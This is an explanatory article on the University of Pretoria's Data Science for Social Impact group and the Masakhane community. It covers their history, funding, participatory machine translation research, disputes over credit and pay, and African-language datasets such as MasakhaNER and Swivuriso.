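# The University of Pretoria's Data Science for Social Impact group and the Masakhane African-language research community

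## The Pretoria group, Masakhane and the people who link them

Data Science for Social Impact (DSFSI) is a research group in the computer science department of the University of Pretoria, in South Africa, and trains the university's students. Masakhane is a separate volunteer community, begun in 2019, whose members build language technology for African languages. Its name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu. Masakhane works mostly online, has members from across the continent and has its own legal body, the Masakhane Research Foundation, with an address in Kenya. Vukosi Marivate, a professor of computer science, leads DSFSI and co-founded Masakhane, and most of the documented links between the two involve him.

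### Natural language processing and low-resource languages

Natural language processing (NLP) means getting computers to handle human language, such as by translating a web page, turning speech into text, or sorting customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable. These programs learn from examples. A translation system needs a parallel corpus, a large collection of sentences paired with their translations, and a speech recogniser needs recordings with transcripts. Such material is abundant for English and French, but there is very little for most of Africa's 2,000 or more languages. Researchers call languages with so little material low-resource.

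"Low-resource" refers to a shortage of data and tools, so a language can have tens of millions of speakers and still be low-resource. Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, illustrated this by comparing Wikipedia article counts with speaker numbers. On 28 May 2020, the Afrikaans Wikipedia had 91,002 articles for 17.5 million speakers, the Zulu Wikipedia had 2,219 for 27.8 million, and Luo, with 4.2 million speakers, had no articles. Afrikaans had about 65 times as many articles per speaker as Zulu. Wikipedia is a rough proxy for everything written in a language, but it is relevant because NLP researchers take much of their raw text from it.

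History explains the gap better than population does. Nekoto and colleagues cite missing keyboards, low access to universities, and the imprisonment of writers for publishing novels in their own languages. They also describe a loop in which a language with little to read online attracts few readers, which gives writers little reason to add more. In *Masakhane*, the community's first paper, Orife, Kreutzer and colleagues (2020) add that existing material was hard to find because much of it was in closed journals or undigitised private collections. Researchers were scarce too. Of 2,695 author affiliations in a count of major NLP conferences published in 2019, five were African. Visa refusals and the price of flights kept the few African researchers apart from one another and from the rest of the field.

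Nekoto and colleagues conclude from this that the shortage of data and the shortage of researchers who speak the languages are parts of the same problem, and that outside specialists cannot solve it alone. Masakhane is based on that premise. Marivate described the everyday consequence to Ndede in *Vukosi Marivate Is Giving African Languages a Voice in the AI Revolution*: South Africa has 12 official languages, yet people have to use English when they write to online systems because that is the language the systems can process.

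### How Masakhane began

Masakhane came out of the Deep Learning Indaba, a gathering for African machine learning researchers that Ndede dates to 2016. *Meet Vukosi Marivate* (Maluleke, 2026) names Marivate among its founders, along with Shakir Mohamed, Ulrich Paquet, Benjamin Rosman and Nyalleng Moorosi. The push towards African-language translation came from two other South Africans, Jade Abbott and Laura Martinus. Their slides, *A Focus on Machine Translation for African Languages*, trace the path from the September 2018 Indaba through weekly reading sessions to a first workshop paper that December and a study of southern African languages in mid-2019. By then they had trained models to translate English into five of South Africa's official languages. They next wanted a way to connect people doing similar work in other countries, and Masakhane started at the 2019 Indaba in Kenya.

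Accounts of who founded Masakhane differ. Orife and colleagues name the event but no founder. They listed their 25 names, including Marivate's, in random order after the symbol ∀, which stands for the whole community, to protest the status attached to author order. In early 2020, Slator's *The Masakhane Project Puts Africa on the Machine Translation Map* identified Abbott and Martinus as co-founders and chief investigators, and Kathleen Siminyu as another chief investigator. Fourie-Basson (2021), at Stellenbosch University, credited only Abbott in *Volunteers develop first machine translation benchmarks for 30 African languages*. The University of Pretoria (2022) has described Marivate as a co-founder.

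These versions are compatible if several people at a conference turned an idea into an organisation, which seems to be roughly what happened. The University of Pretoria's *Congratulations to Dr Vukosi Marivate on his team's joint win* (2021) fits less well. This notice about a Wikimedia Foundation prize for the 2020 translation study says that Marivate "led the team" and that the project gave rise to the Masakhane community. But the study describes a community that already existed and had already published. Marivate is the only one of the study's many authors listed under the University of Pretoria. He contributed substantially to a collective work, and the earliest evidence suggests that Abbott and Martinus started Masakhane.

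### What membership means

According to its website, Masakhane asks newcomers only to accept a code of conduct, after which they can use its mailing list and Slack workspace and attend weekly meetings. They don't need a degree or a background in NLP. But the leadership refuses "parachute research" from the Global North, which it defines as projects that bring no clear value to the community's mission, and it insists that members are researchers and "not just annotators or translators".

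Anyone can join Masakhane, so its membership figures count people who have signed up, and far fewer of them produce results. On 14 February 2020 Orife and colleagues counted 144 participants, from 17 African countries plus Germany and the United States. Only 25 people had published a translation result, and plans for the following year included helping inactive users to contribute. Later in 2020 Nekoto and colleagues reported over 400 participants from at least 20 countries, of whom 33 had supplied the benchmarks, which are published test scores for comparison with later systems. In 2023 the community gave its size as over 1,000 researchers in *Masakhane*, its entry for an Ars Electronica arts and technology prize. By 2026 it had more than 3,000 "researchers and innovators", according to Ndede, who attributes the figure to Marivate.

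The growth is real under any interpretation, but it is harder to tell how much of it is growth in working researchers, and the 2020 ratios are a reason for caution.

### The Foundation and the African Languages Hub

Unlike a mailing list, the Masakhane Research Foundation can hold grants, and it is the part of Masakhane that deals with donors. Google, the Lacuna Fund (which pays for datasets in places that lack them) and GIZ, the German development agency, supported the community's earlier work, partly with computing credits. The sums have since grown. The Gates Foundation's grant record, *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025), lists $4,998,785 over 40 months for language models and tools. The grant was made in September 2025, and the recipient's address is in Kilifi, on the Kenyan coast.

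The Foundation's largest undertaking is the Masakhane African Languages Hub. It took shape while donors were looking for a single organisation through which to support the field. Devex's *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models* reported that Masakhane was in talks with a group of funders, the AI for Development Funders Collaborative, about filling that role. Applications to run the Hub were due by 9 March 2025, according to the job notice *Hub Director*, and Chenai Chair got the post. She had led projects at the Mozilla Foundation, including its collection of East African speech, and founded My Data Rights (Africa), which works on data governance from a feminist perspective. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* still quoted her as director in 2026. Siminyu, one of the chief investigators of 2020, chairs the Foundation's board. Tajuddeen Gwadabe, formerly the Foundation's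 research programme manager, oversees the Hub's projects.

Masakhane's description of the Hub sets out three lines of work (data, research and innovation) and a goal of empowering one billion Africans by 2029. That goal is too vague to check. A narrower one, good datasets for more than 50 African languages, is easier to hold the Hub to, and funding has started to go toward it. HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative* (2026) reported a January call for datasets in 50 languages, backed by Google.org (Google's charitable arm), the British foreign office, Canada's International Development Research Centre and the Gates Foundation.

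LINGUA Africa, which the Masakhane African Languages Hub counts as its third cycle of calls, followed later in 2026, with Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, the Gates Foundation and Google.org as partners. It offered each project up to $250,000 in cash and up to $400,000 in computing credits, iAfrica reported. There were more than 800 applications, according to the Hub's *Announcement Successful Applicants*, and 26 succeeded. Microsoft's list of winners includes a Luganda medical speech project and a corpus of Tanzanian Sign Language. Five of the 26 lead organisations are listed as based outside Africa: three in the United States, one in France and one in the United Arab Emirates. Only one lead organisation is South African, and the University of Pretoria is not among the 26.

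Masakhane began with volunteers training models on free computing time, and it now also distributes money from outside funders. The Pretoria group has no visible role in running that funding work.

### The Pretoria group

Data Science for Social Impact (DSFSI) is much smaller and more conventional than Masakhane. Marivate is its principal investigator, and it sits in the university's Faculty of Engineering, Built Environment and Information Technology. The group works in two areas, data science for society and local-language NLP. In the first, it tries to make data more useful to public decision-makers, and has produced a dashboard and data repository on COVID-19 in South Africa. In the second, it develops new data, tools and methods for African languages. Group members consider the two areas complementary. They argue that work on social problems taught them to treat a system's users as part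 of the research and to look for other ways of gathering data when the usual ones fail.

The group gives no headcount on its main pages, but it appears to be a productive university laboratory, far smaller than Masakhane. For 2022 it advertised places for two Honours students (Honours is a one-year degree after the bachelor's) and two master's students, tied to scholarships from South Africa's National Research Foundation. It also takes doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. In 2026 its GitHub page showed 62 repositories and a registry of more than 50 datasets in South African and other African languages.

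The group has several sources of funding. Absa, a South African bank, sponsors the chair in data science that Marivate has held since about 2018. The University of Pretoria's *UP's Prof Vukosi Marivate marks six years as ABSA Chair* (2024) says the partnership has paid for research and for programmes that train young data scientists, but gives no amount. Zindi's *Data Science Research, Data Science For Social Impact* lists fellowships, teaching and research assistantships, and money from individual projects for students who applied in 2025. The group has also offered two postdoctoral fellowships with the university's mathematicians and its researchers in African languages.

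### The ties between them

Marivate's position is the best-documented tie. Besides calling him a co-founder, the University of Pretoria described him in 2024 as chief investigator of the Masakhane Research Foundation. In March 2026, BusinessTech's *UP's Prof Vukosi Marivate appointed to UN Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026), which the university supplied, still described him as "a chief investigator" there. "A" is more accurate, since several people have shared the title from the start.

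The group and the community also claim some of the same work. DSFSI lists Masakhane NLP and Masakhane Translate among its project highlights. Masakhane names the Universities of Pretoria and the Witwatersrand at the bottom of its site, without explaining what either contributes. The University of Pretoria has said that members of its computer science department worked on the prize-winning translation study. Papers and datasets that group members other than Marivate co-authored with Masakhane researchers are firmer evidence of their links to the community than such statements.

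A third, institutional link is a fellowship that Data Science for Social Impact offers with data.org, a non-profit organisation. In its *Call for Applications*, the group describes the fellowship as a collaboration with "AfriDSAI/Masakhane". AfriDSAI is the African Institute for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence, based at the university. Marivate is its founding director, so this link again involves a position that Marivate holds. The slash does not make clear whether Masakhane was a full partner in the fellowship or took part through the institute.

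### Marivate's other roles

Marivate also holds positions outside Pretoria and Masakhane. In February 2026 the United Nations General Assembly appointed him to its 40-member scientific panel on AI. By June he was also on an expert panel that South Africa's communications minister had asked to redraft the country's AI policy, Maluleke reports.

Lelapa AI, a South African company that sells language technology, is another link between the same few people. Marivate co-founded it. The World Economic Forum's *Vukosi Marivate* profile listed him as "co-founder and CTO" in July 2024, but only as "co-founder" in 2025. The chief executive is another co-founder, Pelonomi Moiloa, who was preparing in September 2026 to take the company's products outside Africa, according to Whitehead's *Lelapa AI Adds Voice Generation and Looks Beyond Africa* (2026). Abbott also works there, according to Lelapa AI's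 *The Team*, and holds a master's degree from Pretoria.

Marivate's other role is on the steering committee of the Lacuna Fund, according to an undated data.org profile, *Dr. Vukosi Marivate*. The profile was written while he was still an associate professor, a rank he held as late as December 2024. The Lacuna Fund has paid for several Masakhane datasets, including ones for translation, sentiment analysis and speech. Marivate has therefore held roles at a funder of African-language data, in the community that makes it and at a company that sells products in the same field. This overlap matters to the question of who owns the data.

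## How participatory research works: the 2020 machine translation study

In November 2020, Nekoto and colleagues published a translation study that explains how Masakhane works and reports the first large batch of results. Their central claim is that translation research on African languages had stalled because some of the people it depends on were missing, and that an open community could bring them in.

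### The people translation research needs

Nekoto and colleagues divide the work into six roles. Content creators write or record material in a language, and translators put it into another. Curators choose the texts that go into a dataset and check their quality. Language technologists train models on the dataset, and evaluators judge the output and report what needs fixing. Stakeholders are the people the results affect, usually speakers of one of the two languages, and their demand motivates everyone else's work.

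English and French have plenty of people in every role, but for most African languages the process has problems at several stages. A curator who can't read Fon, a language of Benin, can't tell whether a Fon sentence matches its English partner, so misaligned and misspelt pairs end up in the dataset. There are few technologists, and they often lack the computing power needed to use methods from wealthy laboratories. Outside evaluators usually don't speak the language and rely on automatic scores.

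As a remedy, Nekoto and colleagues propose filling the roles with people who speak the language or come from a country where others speak it. Where that isn't possible, people in different roles should at least teach one another. They call this participatory research because people without research training take part in the research itself. On their scale, participation ranges from crowdsourcing, in which contributors only supply data, to "extreme citizen science", in which they also help define the problem and interpret the results. Masakhane aimed for the latter, partly because the people who made the data in earlier crowdsourcing projects had little contact with the people who trained the models, which had caused problems.

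### How Masakhane filled the roles

The first recruits came from the Deep Learning Indaba, local meetups and universities, and later ones from Twitter, workshops and press coverage. Members needed no qualifications and had no fixed roles. Someone might join because they wanted school materials in their own language, learn to train a model, and then advise writers on what kind of text the model still lacked. Members voted on the agendas of the weekly meetings and published the notes, so people who missed a few weeks could still follow the work.

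Beginners could do the technical work in a browser. They learned from tutorials how to train a model with JoeyNMT, a translation toolkit written for novices, on Google Colab, a service that offers free computing time. Participants chose the language pair they cared about and submitted their finished models through GitHub, a site for sharing code, as "pull requests", which are proposed additions that others can inspect before accepting them. Each submission included the trained model, its settings and the steps for preparing the data, so that anyone could repeat the work. It also kept the contributor's name attached to the result.

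Researchers from outside Africa could also join, and many of the more experienced ones became mentors. In return, they learned about the languages and the people who would use the systems. Other participants created new data. A Nigerian team translated its own writings, including religious stories and undergraduate theses, into Yoruba and Igbo. A Namibian participant held sessions with Damara speakers to collect and translate phrases about clothing, songs and prayers. In South Africa, a translator at parliament helped a technologist obtain translated parliamentary records that were officially public but hard to access because they were behind internal tools.

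In a voluntary survey in February 2020, 86.5% of respondents said Masakhane had helped them find mentors or collaborators. The survey seems to have had 37 respondents, so this would be 32 people. People who had benefited from the community were probably more likely to answer.

### What the volunteers produced

In the published study, 32 participants contributed 45 benchmarks. Forty of these are for translation from English into 32 African languages, and the rest are from French or into English. A revised preprint by Nekoto and colleagues, dated 6 November 2020, gives 46 benchmarks, 33 contributors and 39 African target languages. The preprint's list of scores adds only one benchmark, for Cinyanja, and contains 33 target languages from English, so the figure of 39 looks like a mistake.

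Most of the models were trained on JW300, a since-withdrawn collection of Jehovah's Witnesses texts in over 300 languages, and the test sentences came from the same collection. Nekoto and colleagues picked the English sentences that appeared in the most languages and kept them out of the training data for every language. This stopped models from being tested on sentences they were trained on, but the selection favoured sentences that appear often in religious publications.

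To test the models on other material, the community asked speakers to correct the machine translations. Eleven volunteers did so in nine languages, often with help from family or friends. The texts were a COVID-19 survey of 39 questions and statements, and extracts from TED talks. The volunteers reviewed 707 translations within ten days, according to the study, although its breakdown by language adds up to 747. Nekoto and colleagues believe this was the first human evaluation of a machine translation system for many of the languages.

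### BLEU and HTER

The study relies mainly on two measures. BLEU, the standard automatic score, counts how many words and short word sequences in the machine's output also appear in a reference translation. It runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. For HTER (human-targeted translation edit rate), a person corrects the output, and the score is the number of edits divided by the number of words in the corrected text, so lower is better. An edit adds, deletes or replaces a word, or moves a phrase.

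Suppose a model produces "The clinic opens at eight in the evening" and the correct text is "The clinic opens at eight in the morning". The editor replaces one word out of eight:

HTER = 1 ÷ 8 = 0.125

For BLEU, seven of the eight single words match, six of the seven pairs, five of the six triples and four of the five sequences of four words. BLEU is the fourth root of the product of these shares, multiplied by 100, with a penalty for output that is too short (which doesn't apply here):

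7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 0.5, and the fourth root of 0.5 is about 0.84, so BLEU ≈ 84

The sentence scores very well on both measures, but a patient who relied on it would arrive twelve hours late. HTER can also go above 1. If the machine produces ten wrong words where the correct text has eight, the editor replaces eight and deletes two, so the score is 10 ÷ 8, or 1.25.

### Why the test scores misled

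Most of the models looked respectable on the JW300 test, but for some languages the results looked very different when judged by the volunteers' corrections. The table shows three of these languages. Its fourth column shows BLEU recalculated with the corrected text as the reference.

| Language | Training sentences | BLEU, JW300 test | BLEU, corrected COVID survey | HTER, COVID survey | HTER, TED talks |
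|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.30 | 0.27 | 1.11 | not evaluated |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.85 | 11.94 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.62 | 85.92 | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The Dendi model had very little training data, and its translations of the survey were useless, although its BLEU score of 22 suggests that it could translate something. The evaluator made more edits than there were words in the corrected text, so translating from scratch would have been no slower. The model had probably learned some stock phrases from religious texts, which helped only on a test full of similar phrases.

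The Igbo and Yoruba models had almost the same amount of training data and similar JW300 scores, but those scores did not predict how much editing their COVID survey translations would need. The Yoruba output needed about 9 edits per 100 words, while the Igbo output needed more than 80. Nekoto and colleagues attribute the gap to Igbo's many dialects. The training data and the model's output mixed dialects, but the evaluator had to settle on one.

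Nekoto and colleagues conclude that JW300 scores overstated translation quality in every language except Yoruba, and that the amount of training data was a better guide. But Swahili scored 60.47 against the corrected TED talks and 48.94 on JW300, so it was also an exception by that comparison. Scores against the corrected talks are also inflated, since editors who start from the machine's wording tend to keep some of it. The low scores for Dendi and Igbo are therefore stronger evidence of poor translation.

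All of these figures are based on little text. The survey had only 39 sentences, and the TED samples had between 30 and 120. The evaluators were self-selected, and most languages seem to have had only one, so a lenient editor could make a model look better than it was. This may partly explain why the Yoruba model's result on the survey was so different from its result on the talks. The two Hausa evaluators for the survey agreed only modestly on individual sentences, with a correlation of 0.56 between their scores.

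The larger gap in the evidence is that the study had no comparison group, such as a conventional team given the same languages and the same amount of time. Nekoto and colleagues present the whole project as an experiment on whether participatory research can help translation for low-resource languages, and they judge it by the number and variety of people, languages and results. The study shows that volunteers, many of them new to the field, could build and evaluate dozens of models, but not whether they did it better or more cheaply than a paid team would have.

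Later evidence doesn't settle this either. Belay, Hussen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AfricaNLP*, examined about 1,900 papers from 2005 to 2025 and found that research on African languages grew much faster after 2019. They credit grassroots communities, but also new kinds of language model that need less data and that spread in the same years. Marivate and Masakhane's Tajuddeen Gwadabe are co-authors, so this is partly an insiders' view. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) goes further and argues that the field's recent growth could not have happened without Masakhane and similar organisations. The nearest thing to a comparison comes from *Vavanagi* (2026), a paper on a community-run platform for the Hula language of Papua New Guinea. It cites evidence that community-led documentation can produce larger and better datasets than visiting linguists do. That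 makes Masakhane's premise more plausible, though documenting a language differs from training translation models.

### The ∀ sign and the Wikimedia award

Like Masakhane's first paper, the study opens its list of authors with ∀, the logical symbol for "for all". Then come 48 names. Wilhelmina Nekoto's is first and Marivate's is second, a position that in many computing papers would suggest a large share of the work. Here it suggests nothing of the kind, because the names run in reverse alphabetical order of first name, from Wilhelmina down to Abdallah. Marivate is second because "Vukosi" begins with a V. (One person seems to appear twice, as Tajudeen Kolawole and as Kolawole Tajudeen.)

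The publisher's catalogue entry for the paper omits the symbol and begins with Nekoto, and other researchers cite the work the same way. The symbol was meant to spread the credit, but most of the visible credit now goes to the author who came last in the alphabet.

In 2021 the study was a joint winner of the first Research Award of the Year from the Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation behind Wikipedia. The University of Pretoria credited Marivate with leading the team, which it described as members of its computer science department working with researchers from a master's programme in Ghana. The author list doesn't support this, because it spans dozens of institutions and doesn't identify a leader. The study also has no statement of who did what. Stellenbosch University publicised the award too, and gave journalists the contact details of Masakhane and of its own co-author, Herman Kamper.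 Marivate's research group, Data Science for Social Impact, was more exact than his university, writing in *Introducing Masakhane WEB* (2021) that Masakhane had received the award.

### Masakhane Web

That post announced a website where the public could try the community's models. Its developers were Catherine Gitau, Salomon Kabongo Kabenamualu, Abiodun Modupe and Marivate, who came from the Pretoria group and the master's programme in Ghana. These developers match the university's description of the prize-winning team much better than the study's author list does, so the university may have confused the two projects. The university's announcement also mentioned a translation service due within weeks.

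Masakhane Web is the clearest example of the Pretoria group building on the community's work. The group used money from Mozilla's fund for open-source software to build a website where people could use translation models that volunteers across the continent had trained. The group also released the code, including an interface that let other programs request translations.

Marivate, Gitau and colleagues (2021) report in *Masakhane WEB* that the community had built models for more than 38 African languages. The Masakhane WEB site was meant to host these models and collect contributions from users, which could become data for retraining. Any visitor who spoke the language could in effect do some of an evaluator's or translator's work. The project's description doesn't give the number of contributors or show whether their contributions improved the models. According to the description, the site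 was for research only and none of the models was fit for everyday use, which is consistent with the results for Dendi and Igbo. Two interns at Data Science for Social Impact, Richard Lastrucci and Isheanesu Dzingirai, improved and documented the site in 2022 and 2023.

### Unpaid work and uneven credit

Masakhane's first models depended on unpaid work. Nekoto and colleagues were open about this, and they set no quotas for evaluators because the work was voluntary. The arrangement is easy to defend for a project of that kind, since contributors chose their own language, learned a marketable skill and could put their name to a public result. More than ten went on to publish at conference workshops. But the relatives and friends who helped judge translations got none of these benefits, and most of the community's 400 or so members appear in the author list only collectively, as ∀.

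The arrangement is harder to defend when someone else sets the task. For *Building Better* (2024), Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad surveyed people who work on languages with little data. Of the 81 respondents, more than 67% said that at least once they had not received proper credit, such as pay for annotation (labelling data by hand) or authorship of a paper. Some of that work had taken more than a month. People often took part because they belonged to a community or participatory project, while others had come to believe the work would help their careers.

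Ousidhoum and colleagues explain why this happens so often with smaller languages. Commercial crowdsourcing platforms have few speakers of them, so researchers turn to friends and online communities, where there are no agreed rules on pay or credit. Personal ties build trust, but they also make it harder to refuse requests. The survey doesn't show how Masakhane compares with other communities. Its respondents came from many parts of the world, their projects were anonymous, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Still, it describes a risk for any community like Masakhane.

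Some of the model's supporters make the same criticism. *Decolonizing NLP for “Low-resource Languages”*, an essay Nekoto later wrote with the Stanford researchers Ògúnrẹ̀mí and Samuel, praises Masakhane but argues that funders should treat African language workers as professionals. In *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, Marivate (2026) argues that the field now produces models much faster than it can find qualified people to check them, and that it has relied on a small group of speakers whose work often goes unpaid. He wants researchers to report the size of their annotation teams, what they paid them and who held power over whom. He also concedes that people who favour participatory methods, himself included, will make mistakes over pay and repeat old imbalances. His evidence is a selective review of the literature and his own experience, and he invites others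 to test his practical advice.

By 2026 some African-language projects were paying their contributors. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), on a dataset of Kenyan speech, reports that every role was paid above the Kenyan minimum wage. Speakers received 2,000 shillings (about $16) for each hour of recordings that passed checks, and translators received 10 shillings (about 8 cents) a sentence. The annotators for *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset, had contracts that stated their pay, and they could skip documents they found unsuitable. Paying contributors answers the charge of unpaid labour but depends on donors such as the Lacuna Fund and Google.org, from which *AfrIFact* received money. Pay also does not remove every difficulty of community work. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025), on a project that gathered knowledge about food from around the world, supports proper pay and found that this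 way of collecting data gives good results but is slow, laborious and hard to scale.

### Participation without power

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, raise a different objection, which would stand even if everyone were paid. They use Masakhane as a case study and think well of how it ran. Participants influenced the research by voting on agendas and moving between roles, and they could object to or veto a proposal. But they couldn't control how the datasets and models were used afterwards. A company with more data and computing power could take them, improve its own products and give nothing back. Birhane and colleagues warn that corporations could then become the accepted authorities on African languages, partly through the work of volunteers.

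Six of the paper's seven authors worked at Google or its sister company DeepMind, so they knew the kind of company they were describing. They warn about what a company could do with Masakhane's work but give no example of one doing it. They contrast Masakhane with Māori speakers in New Zealand, who recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018 and then kept the recordings away from companies. The contrast shows a tension in Masakhane's approach, because publishing everything let a student with a browser join in but also let a large company use the work on the same terms.

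Birhane and colleagues also say that the benefits of participation, such as confidence and new contacts, are slow to appear and hard to measure. This is a fair reason not to judge Masakhane by BLEU scores alone, but it also makes it difficult to tell when a project has become participatory in name only.

The question has become more pressing as funding has grown. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) treats Masakhane as proof that a network of people can make up for missing state investment, and credits it with training more than 100 African data scientists. It also describes the Masakhane African Languages Hub's current goal of recording 500 hours of speech in each of 50 languages. In 2020, contributors chose the languages and how much work to do. People recording speech to meet the Hub's target are likely to be better paid than the first volunteers, but to have less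 say in the project's purpose.

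## How the shared datasets are built, and what Pretoria contributed

Most of Masakhane's first translation models were trained on religious texts that other people had collected. From 2021, community members also published datasets of text that speakers had labelled by hand, so that any researcher could train models on them and compare results. MasakhaNER 2.0, from 2022, is a useful example of the whole process because its makers documented nearly every step, including the pay.

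### From news articles to labelled names

Named entity recognition (NER) means marking the names of people, places and organisations in a text, along with dates. Programs that answer questions or extract facts from documents rely on it. *MasakhaNER* (Adelani, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) covered ten languages, mostly from West and East Africa and none from the south. *MasakhaNER 2.0* (Adelani, Neubig and colleagues, 2022) introduced a larger dataset of 20 languages, five of them from southern Africa. The researchers chose these 20 partly based on which languages had volunteers in Africa's NLP communities.

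They used news because it exists in many African languages and is full of names. For nine languages they gathered articles, mostly from local outlets. They couldn't find enough text in the other eleven, so they used English and French stories that an earlier project had translated into those languages. Translated text can be stilted, though they noticed no serious problems. The Yoruba articles lacked diacritics (the marks above and below letters), so native speakers added them by hand. Each language ended up with 4,800 to 11,000 sentences.

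Three native speakers labelled the text in each language under a coordinator. The coordinators attended two online workshops, practised on 100 English sentences and then trained their own teams. Annotators were paid $10 an hour and labelled about 200 sentences in that time. At that rate, labelling the smallest collection once, in the Cameroonian language Ghomálá', would have taken an annotator about 24 hours and cost about $240.

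To measure how far the annotators agreed, Adelani and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which discounts the agreement that people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If annotators agree on 90% of items and guessing would produce 60%, kappa is 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 0.75. Perfect agreement gives 1. The published values are very high, from 0.907 for Luo to 1.000 for Ghomálá', but they were calculated after the coordinators had discussed the disagreements with their teams. For Nigerian Pidgin, kappa rose from 0.648 to 0.966 during these discussions. The published values therefore show that each team settled on an answer, but they are weak evidence of how often speakers agree when they work alone.

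Software then flagged likely mistakes, such as an unmarked "Province", a word that is usually part of a name. Checking the flags was voluntary, and the teams for only ten of the 20 languages fixed all of them. The finished data is split into 70% for training models, 10% for adjusting them and 20% for the final test.

### How F1 works

A system that marks names can miss real ones, or it can mark things that aren't names. The F1 score takes account of both errors. Suppose a text contains 10 names and a system marks 8, of which 6 are right:

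Precision (the share of marked names that are right) = 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75

Recall (the share of true names that the system found) = 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

Researchers often multiply the result by 100 and would write 67. F1 is low when either precision or recall is low. If a system marked only one name and got it right, it would have perfect precision but a recall of 0.10, and its F1 would be 0.18.

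Adelani and colleagues took eight language models already trained on large amounts of raw text and trained each one further on the labelled sentences. The best, AfroXLM-R-large, averaged 87.0, with scores from 74.8 in Ghomálá' to 96.2 in chiShona. It is an older model, XLM-R-large, with extra training on African languages. XLM-R-large itself averaged 85.1. These scores are for news, and the models may do worse on casual writing.

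### Zero-shot transfer and the choice of source language

Most African languages have no text with labelled names. A developer can still train a model on labelled text in one language and use it in another. Researchers call this zero-shot transfer because the model gets no labelled examples in the target language. It relies on what the two languages share. English was a common source language because it has so much labelled data.

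To test whether English deserved that place, Adelani and colleagues trained models on each of 42 languages and tested them on their 20 languages. Training on English gave an average F1 of 56.9, while using the best source for each target gave 71.3, about 14 points higher. (The abstract on Marivate's page in the ACL Anthology, a catalogue of language-processing papers, gives the gain as 14%, but the relative gain is about 25%.) The best source was often a language from the same region as the target.

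The gain varied widely by language. F1 for isiXhosa rose from 24.5 with training on English to 83.7 with training on isiZulu, while Swahili gained less than a point. One likely reason is that isiXhosa, isiZulu and chiShona put a name's capital letter after a prefix, as in "isiZulu", whereas models trained on English learn that names start with a capital. These three languages account for nearly half of the total gain. The other 17 gained about 9 points on average.

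Adelani and colleagues, however, identified the best sources by trying them all on labelled test sentences, which a developer starting on a new language wouldn't have. They also tried the program LangRank, which predicts a good source from features such as geographical distance and shared names. Its first choices averaged 64.2, which kept only about half of the advantage over English. Labelling some text may work better, since models trained on 500 sentences, or about two and a half hours of one annotator's work, scored above 75.

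### The same approach in other tasks

*MasakhaPOS* (Dione, Adelani and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar design to grammar. Annotators labelled each word of text in 20 languages as a noun, verb or other part of speech, following an international scheme that was sometimes hard to fit to African languages. The choice of source language mattered here too, and it helped more if the source came from the same language family and had similar word and sentence structure. Geography had been one of the best guides for names, because neighbouring countries' newspapers mention the same people and places.

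AfriSenti is a collection of tweets in 14 African languages (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, *AfriSenti*, 2023). Three annotators judged whether each tweet was positive, negative or neutral, according to *HausaNLP at SemEval-2023 Task 12* (2023), a paper by one of the teams that used the data in a SemEval contest. SemEval is a series of shared tasks, in which teams build systems for the same data and organisers score them in the same way. *SemEval-2023 Task 12* (2023), the organisers' paper, reports that teams also received lists of positive and negative words. Speakers had made some of these lists by hand, but others were translated from existing lists and may miss how people express approval in the language itself.

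Translation had its own contest at WMT 2022, a machine translation conference. Eight teams entered 14 systems, and contributors submitted six datasets. Adelani, Alam and colleagues (2022) reported that average BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation, had risen from 15.09 to 22.60 across 72 language pairs since the previous contest. The contest also used extensive human evaluation. Marivate was one of the report's 18 authors, but the improvement came from the competing teams' systems.

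BRIGHTER, by Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025), extends the work from sentiment to emotion. Fluent speakers labelled texts in 28 languages and could assign several emotions to one text. Some of the data also includes the strength of each emotion. The languages come from Asia, Eastern Europe and Latin America as well as Africa, so BRIGHTER is better described as an international project with African researchers in leading roles than as a Masakhane dataset.

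### Repairing the FLORES test set

Errors in a test set do more damage than errors in training data, because they distort every comparison that relies on the test. A model can translate a sentence correctly and lose marks because the reference translation is wrong. FLORES, a widely used collection of test translations, was the first such test for many African languages. In an early check for *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* (2022), a linguist who speaks Yoruba reviewed 57% of the Yoruba text in FLORES and found misspellings, inconsistent spellings and wrong tone marks.

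For *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024) had native speakers review the public test sentences in Hausa, Northern Sotho, Xitsonga and isiZulu, then released corrected versions. Marivate is the last author and Tajuddeen Gwadabe of Masakhane is another, so the work involved both Pretoria and the wider community. The corrections are arguably as valuable as a new dataset, since researchers had been scoring systems against the faulty text.

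### Swivuriso: 3,000 hours of South African speech

Pretoria played a much larger part in African Next Voices, a project that recorded speech in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Over two years it produced 9,000 hours of recordings in 18 languages with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation, according to the BBC's *Lost in translation*. Data Science for Social Impact led the South African share, about a third of the total. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting dataset, also called Swivuriso, which is Xitsonga for "proverbs" or "sayings". Meta also funded the work.

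Swivuriso has about 500 hours of recorded speech in each of isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sesotho, Setswana and Xitsonga, and about 250 in each of Tshivenda and isiNdebele. (*African languages for AI* (Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare, 2025) lists Sepedi in place of Xitsonga, but the released data contains Xitsonga.) About 2,300 people took part. Applicants passed a short voice test and an identity check, signed a consent contract and recorded themselves, mostly at home, in sessions of up to 20 minutes. Reviewers checked the recordings before annotators transcribed them.

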